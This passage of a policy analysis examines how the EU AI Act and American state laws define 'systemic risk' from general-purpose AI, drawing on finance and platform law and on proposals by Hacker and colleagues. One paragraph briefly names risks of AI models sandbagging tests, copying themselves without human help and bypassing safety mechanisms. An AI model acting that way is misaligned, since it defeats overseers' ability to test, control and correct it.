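OpenAI's "measurable" criterion reflects the last premise, that a risk nobody can test for is a poor basis for a legal duty. A provider that faces a fine needs to know what to look for, and a regulator needs a way to check the provider's assessment. Hacker and colleagues report a concern during the drafting of the Code that including fundamental-rights risks on equal terms would make it hard for providers to calculate costs.

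A long list of risks can also lead providers to produce paperwork without making their models safer. Hacker and colleagues discuss critics' fear of "risk theatre", in which systemic-risk duties create an appearance of control while the actual risks remain uncertain. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where companies followed formal procedures while critical safety problems persisted. The researchers blame a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A provider with forty risks to assess could easily complete a form for each without investigating any of them.

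The Japanese example also counts against short lists, because a company can overlook a problem even more easily when no rule requires it to check. The length of the list probably matters less than whether outsiders check the company's work, as the auditors in Illinois are supposed to do.

Measurability is also a poor criterion for selecting frontier risks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI moved several of the most worrying risks into separate Research Categories because it lacks good tests or a clear understanding of them. They include autonomous replication (a model copying itself and continuing to run without human help), sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and bypassing safety mechanisms. These risks depend on advanced abilities far more clearly than prejudice does. Sandbagging can also make the tests for every other risk unreliable.

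Prejudice against surnames, by contrast, is fairly easy to test for. An evaluator can submit the same application a thousand times, changing only the surname, and count the rejections. The test won't capture everything in a real recruitment process, but it produces a number that a regulator can reproduce. If measurability decided which risks to list, the case for listing large-scale discrimination would be stronger than the case for listing loss of control.

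The short list can be defended if its risks do not have to be strictly measurable, and in practice the Code and the American laws do not require this. The Code makes it compulsory to assess the risk of loss of control, and the three states' laws include models that evade control, although the tests for these risks are immature. That is sensible for risks whose possible harm is extreme, but then severity is again the reason for listing them.

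### Narrow duties or a narrow definition?

Some of the premises support a narrow list of duties, but accepting them does not require a narrow definition of systemic risk. Even if everyone agreed that the old recruitment model posed a systemic risk, these premises would still be reasons not to require a full assessment from its provider. If another law already required the same test, repeating it would waste money. The test would be just as expensive for a small provider, and requiring one would achieve nothing if no good test existed.

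The premise about marginal risk does support a definition that includes novelty, because a model arguably poses no risk if the same harm would happen without it. But it does not support counting only the risks of the most advanced models. A cheap open-weight model six months behind the leaders may add a great deal of risk if it gives people an ability they previously could not afford or could get only through a supervised service. A new leading model available only to twenty vetted companies may add very little, so a definition based on marginal risk might leave it out while having to count the open-weight one.

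Supporters of the frontier-only definition still have a practical argument under the current AI Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks and doesn't let them skip any because they are expensive or hard to test. Until lawmakers separate the definition from the duties, as Hacker and colleagues propose, reading the definition narrowly is the most direct way to keep the list of risks to assess short. However, the Code already offers another way to reduce the work, by letting providers do less for a model that is about as safe as one they know well.

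California's legislature gave the burden on smaller companies as a reason for concentrating on frontier models. In the same findings, it acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might then need further legislation. SB 53 still defines "catastrophic risk" so that, no matter what it helps people do, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations cannot pose one.

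## The case for counting risks of less advanced models

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it has little to do with how advanced the source of a risk is. A small savings bank with outdated software can help start a banking crisis if enough other banks have lent it money. Supporters of the inclusive definition want AI law to use the term in the same way. In their view, "systemic" describes how harm spreads through a system, and less advanced models can cause harm that spreads like this. If both claims are true, a definition limited to the most advanced models leaves out some systemic risks.

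### Systemic risk in finance

In 2010, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board to watch over the stability of the whole financial system. The current version of its founding law, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy and the internal market. The definition does not require the source of the disruption to be large or new, and it adds that all types of financial intermediaries, markets and infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree".

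Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, gave one of the most cited academic definitions, according to Hacker and colleagues: the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". Hacker and colleagues also quote a definition by the law professor Steven Schwarcz that describes the mechanism. One event sets off "a series of successive losses along a chain" of institutions or markets. (An earlier draft by Hacker and colleagues, from 2025, also credits these words to Kaufman, writing in 1995.)

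Suppose five banks form a chain in which each owes the next €60 million, and each has €50 million of capital to absorb losses. If Bank A fails and cannot repay Bank B, B's loss exceeds its capital, so B fails too and cannot repay Bank C, and so on until all five have failed. If each bank had €70 million of capital, B would survive and the failures would stop at Bank A. The damage depends on how much the banks owe each other and how much capital they have, not on how sophisticated Bank A is.

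Finance therefore supports the claim that "systemic" is about how harm spreads. But the analogy fits some AI harms badly. When the old recruitment model rejects applicants because of their surnames, the same fault causes every rejection, and one rejection does not cause the next. This may do as much damage as a chain of failures, but it is not the process Schwarcz's definition describes. Hacker and colleagues accept that AI creates common exposures and points of failure that the traditional definitions do not fully capture. They are extending the financial concept, and a critic can fairly ask them to justify the extension.

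### Systemic risk in platform law

The Digital Services Act is a closer precedent. It does not define systemic risk. Article 34 instead lists four groups of risks that very large platforms and search engines must assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

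A separate article limits this duty to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Hacker and colleagues point out in their 2025 draft that a platform can create systemic risks without cutting-edge technology if enough people use it.

The list covers large-scale discrimination without requiring one failure to cause another, so it fits the surname prejudice better than the financial definitions do. The two digital laws also address harms that spread in different ways, since harm on a platform passes from user to user, while the AI Act addresses harm that passes from a model into the products built on it.

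The Digital Services Act also uses the word "specific", but it applies the word to providers' risk assessments, which must be "specific to their services". A video platform, for example, cannot copy a search engine's assessment. In the AI Act, the risk itself must be specific. A defender of the frontier-only definition could argue that lawmakers knew the wording of the Digital Services Act and deliberately chose narrower words. That is a good argument about what the AI Act means, but it does not show that the choice was wise.

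### Can less advanced models cause systemic harm?

Several of the six cases discussed earlier involve harm from models well behind the frontier. Hacker and colleagues give reasons why an older model may be more dangerous than a newer one. Companies may have built it into many products, so a fault would affect them all, and the owners of critical systems may have no good way to update it. Attackers have had time to learn its weaknesses, and it is cheaper to run. Its developer may have moved its safety staff to newer models, so the old one gets fewer fixes.

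These reasons are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Hacker and colleagues cite one paper as showing that old AI causes recurring failures in banks. But its title describes using generative AI to find the causes of failures in "legacy banking systems", which suggests that old banking software caused the failures and that AI was a possible remedy. Their examples also include facial recognition and crime-prediction software, which usually have one narrow purpose, while Article 3(65) covers only general-purpose models.

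Nudification tools are better evidence, because an image generator can count as a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines. Open-weight models that match the cyber abilities of closed ones within months are better evidence still, at least of foreseeable harm. The claim that less advanced general-purpose models can do systemic harm therefore has good support, but only from a few kinds of risk. For old language models used in recruitment or lending, supporters have mostly explained how the harm could happen and have not measured it.

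### Four criteria that ignore capability

Hacker and colleagues propose their own test for systemic risk. They derive it from definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and it has four criteria:

- **Scale:** the harm affects a large part of a system, not just a few people.
- **Collective harm:** the damage can exceed the sum of the harms to individuals. Many false statements, for example, can together destroy trust in shared sources of information.
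- **Irreversibility:** the damage may be difficult or impossible to undo.
- **Complexity:** parts of the system interact, so effects can cascade and nobody can fully predict them.

The old recruitment model meets the first criterion if it screens a large share of the applicants with the surnames it disfavours. It meets the second if the group as a whole loses access to a profession, because the next generation then has fewer contacts and role models there. It meets the third because correcting the model does not give people back the years they spent out of work. Complexity is harder to show. Hacker and colleagues argue that discrimination reinforces stereotypes, which then affect housing and credit as well as jobs, but that connection is much looser than a debt between two banks.

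They do not specify whether a risk has to meet all four criteria, or how much harm is enough to meet any of them. In the 2025 draft they applied the test to weapons, discrimination, false statements, cybersecurity and environmental damage, and all five qualified. Only isolated harms failed, such as a single biased answer or a wrong birthday. The test separates widespread harm from isolated harm but gives little help with cases in between. A provider whose model has misinformed 50,000 tenants about their rights could not tell from the criteria whether the model poses a systemic risk.

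The Code also lists irreversibility and cascading effects as contributing characteristics, but Hacker and colleagues would not require a link to high-impact capabilities as well.

### Four levels at which harm can arise

Hacker and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise. The table adds what the provider of one model could examine at each level and what it would need from others.

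| Level | Example | What the provider can examine | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | A biased language model distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time | Bias in its own model | How its customers use the model |
| Several models | Institutions use models trained on similar data, which make the same mistakes together | Its own model's mistakes | Competitors' results on the same cases |
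| Model with platform | A platform spreads harmful images that its chatbot produces | What the model will produce | The platform's data on who sees the images |
| Model with institution | Police use software that turns past bias into decisions about patrols | Bias in the predictions | Police records of patrols and their results |

Article 55 gives duties to the provider of each model, so it works best for risks from a single model. Even then, a provider may not know how its customers use the model, but it can ask them and test the model for the uses they describe.

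When several models are involved, the harm comes from correlated failure, which no provider can detect by testing only its own model. Financial regulators have had the same difficulty. Schwarcz (2018), in *Systematic Regulation of Systemic Risk*, criticises the rules made after the financial crisis as "unduly entity-based", because they largely ignore markets and other critical parts of the financial system. A law that only imposes duties on individual AI providers is open to the same criticism.

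The European Systemic Risk Board shows one way to fill the gap. It collects information about the whole financial system and ranks the risks it finds. A similar body for AI could send the same thousand job applications to ten companies' models and count how many applicants all ten reject. Providers could not do this as easily because they would need access to their competitors' recruitment products. But the board's main tools are warnings and recommendations, so an AI body modelled on it would still depend on other authorities to make companies act.

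When a company combines a model with a platform, the Digital Services Act may apply as well. Hacker and colleagues propose a "reciprocal risk analysis" in three parts. The platform would reassess its existing risks in light of the AI it has added, the model's risks would be reassessed in the context of the platform, and both assessments would cover new risks created by the combination. A company that adds a chatbot to its search engine, for example, would have to measure the chatbot's error rate and also examine how many people see each error and whether they still visit the original sources.

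This would help only with very large platforms. If ten job sites with 10 million users each adopted the same model, it would affect up to 100 million users. But none of the sites would have to assess systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, because each would be below the Act's threshold of 45 million users. The 2025 draft acknowledges that powerful models used outside the major platforms fall into a regulatory gap unless the Commission designates them.

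The harm can be hardest for a provider to see when an institution relies on its model. Suppose software predicts more crime in one district, and the police send more patrols there. The extra patrols record more offences, and when those records are fed back into the software, they seem to confirm its prediction. A provider can test the software before selling it, but this loop begins only once the police act on the predictions. To detect it, the police would have to compare districts and give the provider their findings, which requires duties for institutions as well as for providers.

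Removing the specificity requirement would bring all four levels into the definition, but Article 55 would address only one of them well. The Code requires signatories to consider interactions with other models but does not give them the data to assess those interactions.

### One term with several meanings

Researchers on AI use "systemic risk" in different ways. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, tried to record how the academic literature describes such risks. They began with 1,781 documents from three databases. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, and the team selected 86 documents. From these it identified 50 sources of systemic risk, such as unclear responsibility and gaps in knowledge, and 13 categories:

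- control, security, and warfare;
- democracy, information, governance, and the concentration of power;
- discrimination, and fundamental rights;
- the economy, and the environment;
- irreversible social change, and harms to non-humans, which include the creation of AI that can suffer.

Uuk and colleagues quote Article 3(65) and adopt its definition, but in practice they treat systemic risks as large-scale threats to societies or economies. Their search terms included "catastrophic risk", "existential risk" and "societal harm", and none concerned high-impact capabilities. A paper about prejudice in old models could therefore enter the review as easily as one about the newest models. Discrimination is one of the 13 categories, which shows that academics regard it as a large-scale risk of AI, but not that it meets the specificity requirement.

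The taxonomy also describes risks without judging how plausible they are. Uuk and colleagues based this first version on a rapid review of the documents. It is not independent support for Hacker and colleagues, because Atoosa Kasirzadeh is an author of both works.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses "systemic risk" only for the effects of widespread deployment, which is almost the reverse of the frontier-only definition. A single terrorist attack planned with a model's help would not easily fit this usage, although weapons assistance is on the Code's compulsory list. An ordinary model that changed how millions of people find work could fit it well.

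Hacker and colleagues call the link between systemic risk and the most advanced models a "conceptual error". That is too strong if it means that lawmakers misused a term with an established meaning, because the term has several, and lawmakers may define a term for the purposes of one law. A better criticism is that providers need not assess a serious risk under Article 55 if the definition leaves it out. This supports amending the Act much more than it supports a different reading of the current text. Hacker and colleagues seem to agree, because they accept that the level reading prevails for now.

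### Is a broad definition too vague?

The Digital Services Act already uses a broad concept of systemic risk, and Hacker and colleagues summarise its critics' concerns. Rachel Griffin argues that officials, companies and campaigners have to make contested value judgements when they turn this concept into concrete measures. An open-ended list of risks is flexible, but it leaves room for political pressure and bargaining by the platforms. Andrea Palumbo asks how much political discretion the law may delegate, and to whom. In his view, financial regulators have clearer mandates and indicators.

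Michele Loi, Matteo Fabbri and Andrea Ferrario describe a "convergence problem", in which experts from different fields can reach incompatible conclusions without any of them making a mistake. In the recruitment example, a computer scientist might find only a small difference in rejection rates between surnames, while a sociologist might find that many people with those surnames have stopped applying. Regulators and platforms have no principled way to choose between such conclusions.

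One reply is that finance has worked with a vague term for decades. Kaufman and Scott wrote in 2003 that systemic risk "is not clearly defined". Six years later, Taylor's *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* described the term as still "vague and amorphous". According to *Systemic Risks and Macroprudential Bank Regulation*, a review of the field, American regulators have to act without a consensus on how to define or measure systemic risk.

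This shows that regulators can work without an agreed definition, but not that they work well. Kaufman and Scott also report accusations that bank regulators have unintentionally contributed to systemic risk. The financial literature undermines Hacker and colleagues' claim that financial regulation uses "precise technical definitions". The precision of banking rules probably comes less from the definition than from the figures, such as assets and market share, used to decide which banks have extra duties.

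A stronger reply is that the AI Act's current definition is also vague, as the disputes over what "specific" and "most advanced" mean show. Officials have discretion under a narrow definition too, and Hacker and colleagues warn in their draft that the Commission could decline to designate a model for political reasons.

Providers would still face fines for misjudging the definition if one vague version replaced another. The objection therefore supports adding a published list of risks and some figures for scale to any broad definition. It does little to justify keeping the specificity requirement, which has not made the law clear.

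### Would known harms crowd out catastrophic ones?

A company whose ten skilled evaluators all work on weapons and cyberattacks would have to hire more or reassign some if it also had to test for bias. The AI Office would face the same choice with its own staff. People who fear a catastrophe may therefore oppose the inclusive definition even if they think discrimination is a serious harm. In their 2025 draft, Hacker and colleagues write, without citing a source, that the major American providers and campaigners on existential risk both wanted the Code to concentrate on AI safety.

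Some of the work overlaps, however. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures that providers of large models could take. The experts considered four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, chemical to nuclear weapons, and harmful bias. Three measures each had more than 60% agreement for all four risks:

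- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information (70% to 91%, depending on the risk);
- risk assessments before release (70% to 86%);
- audits by outsiders before release (62% to 87%).

A company that has set up these procedures for weapons could extend them to bias for less than it would cost to start again. But the survey's figures are expert opinions, not measured effects, and the experts were asked to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised them. Only 7.9% of the experts came from industry. The procedures would also need different specialists for each risk, because a virologist cannot judge whether a recruitment test is fair.

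Another reply is that catastrophes may not always begin with a single dramatic event. Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy mentions a scenario by Kasirzadeh in which several risks build up together and destabilise society. If that is realistic, ignoring smaller, spreading harms means ignoring one route to catastrophe. The scenario is speculative, though, and the taxonomy does not assess how likely it is.

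The most practical answer to the concern about catastrophic risks is to set priorities. EU law requires the European Systemic Risk Board to identify and rank systemic risks, so a broad definition does not mean treating all risks as equally urgent. Article 55 of the AI Act does not require ranking, so the concern would be justified if lawmakers widened the definition and changed nothing else.

### Fixing the meaning of "most advanced"

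In their 2025 draft, Hacker and colleagues proposed a "static" interpretation of "most advanced" that would not require lawmakers to amend the Act. The term would refer to a fixed point, such as the models available when the Act entered into force in August 2024, or to a level of capability that changes little over time. A model that once met the standard would keep meeting it, which would solve the moving-target problem.

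The Commission rejects a fixed level in its guidelines, and Hacker and colleagues left the proposal out of the 2026 version of their paper. A fixed level would also have made the systemic-risk class grow every year, because more small models would reach the level of August 2024 as training became cheaper. That might be desirable for cyber offence, where old abilities remain dangerous, but it could bring in many small companies.

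A fixed standard would also not help with the surname prejudice, because it changes which models the law covers but leaves the specificity requirement in place.

### Separating the definition from the duties

The 2026 version instead recommends that lawmakers define systemic risk broadly, without reference to the most advanced models, and separately state which models the Article 55 duties cover. Hacker and colleagues mention four possible thresholds for this: training compute, benchmark performance, release after a certain date, and the size of the provider.

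These thresholds would openly serve practical purposes, such as sparing small companies, giving everyone a clear rule, or directing enforcement to the most likely sources of harm. The law would no longer imply that a model below them poses no systemic risk, since it might. This addresses a concern Hugging Face raised about the Code, that rules designed around large developers put small and open ones at a disadvantage.

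Hacker and colleagues would also drop the condition that a risk must have a significant impact on the Union market. In their view, the requirement of negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, together with the other elements of the definition, filters risks well enough. The EU adopted the general-purpose rules under its power to harmonise the internal market. That power does not seem to require a market-impact condition, since the EU also used it to adopt the Digital Services Act, which has none.

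How much the proposal would change depends on the thresholds. Suppose a company with 30 employees trained a language model with 3 × 10^24 operations in 2024. Employers across the EU now use it to screen 20 million job applications a year, and it is biased against certain surnames. Under the broad definition, this bias is a systemic risk. The table compares this model with two other hypothetical models: a large company's outdated model from 2023, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, and a small company's new model, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, that is among the best in the world.

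| Possible threshold | Small company's widely used model | Large company's outdated model | Small company's leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | No duties | Duties | Duties |
| Benchmark results close to the best | No duties | No duties | Duties |
| Release after August 2025 | No duties | No duties | Duties |
| Large provider | No duties | Duties | No duties |
| Many users | Duties | Duties, if many people still use it | No duties at first |

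None of the four thresholds that Hacker and colleagues mention would make the small company assess its widely used model. The law would recognise the risk, but nobody would have to examine it under Article 55. Their list does not include the threshold in the last row, which is based on reach, although they praise the Digital Services Act for using one. They list the thresholds only as examples, so lawmakers could add reach without abandoning the proposal.

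They would also have to decide how the thresholds combine. If the duties applied only to models that met every threshold, they would cover very few models, and a small company's leading model would be exempt because of the company's size. If meeting any one threshold were enough, the list would do little to protect small companies. Hacker and colleagues do not address this.

A reach threshold would heavily burden the 30-person company if the company had to meet every requirement for a leading model, including tests for help with biological weapons. Lawmakers could avoid this by matching the duties to the reason a model is in the class. A company whose model qualified only through its number of users would test for harms that grow with use, such as bias and false statements. The surname test described earlier would cost far less than a laboratory trial. But the company would learn its user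 numbers only after release, so it would start its assessment when the model was already screening applicants.

The proposal would give the leading developers more work even if the same models stayed in the class, because a broader definition would add discrimination and false statements to their list of risks. Supporters of the frontier-only definition who want a short list would therefore still object, unless lawmakers also set priorities among the risks.

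The duties would also not cover correlated failure. A broad definition would let the Commission call the combined effect of ten small companies' models a systemic risk, but the proposal does not assign anyone to compare the models.
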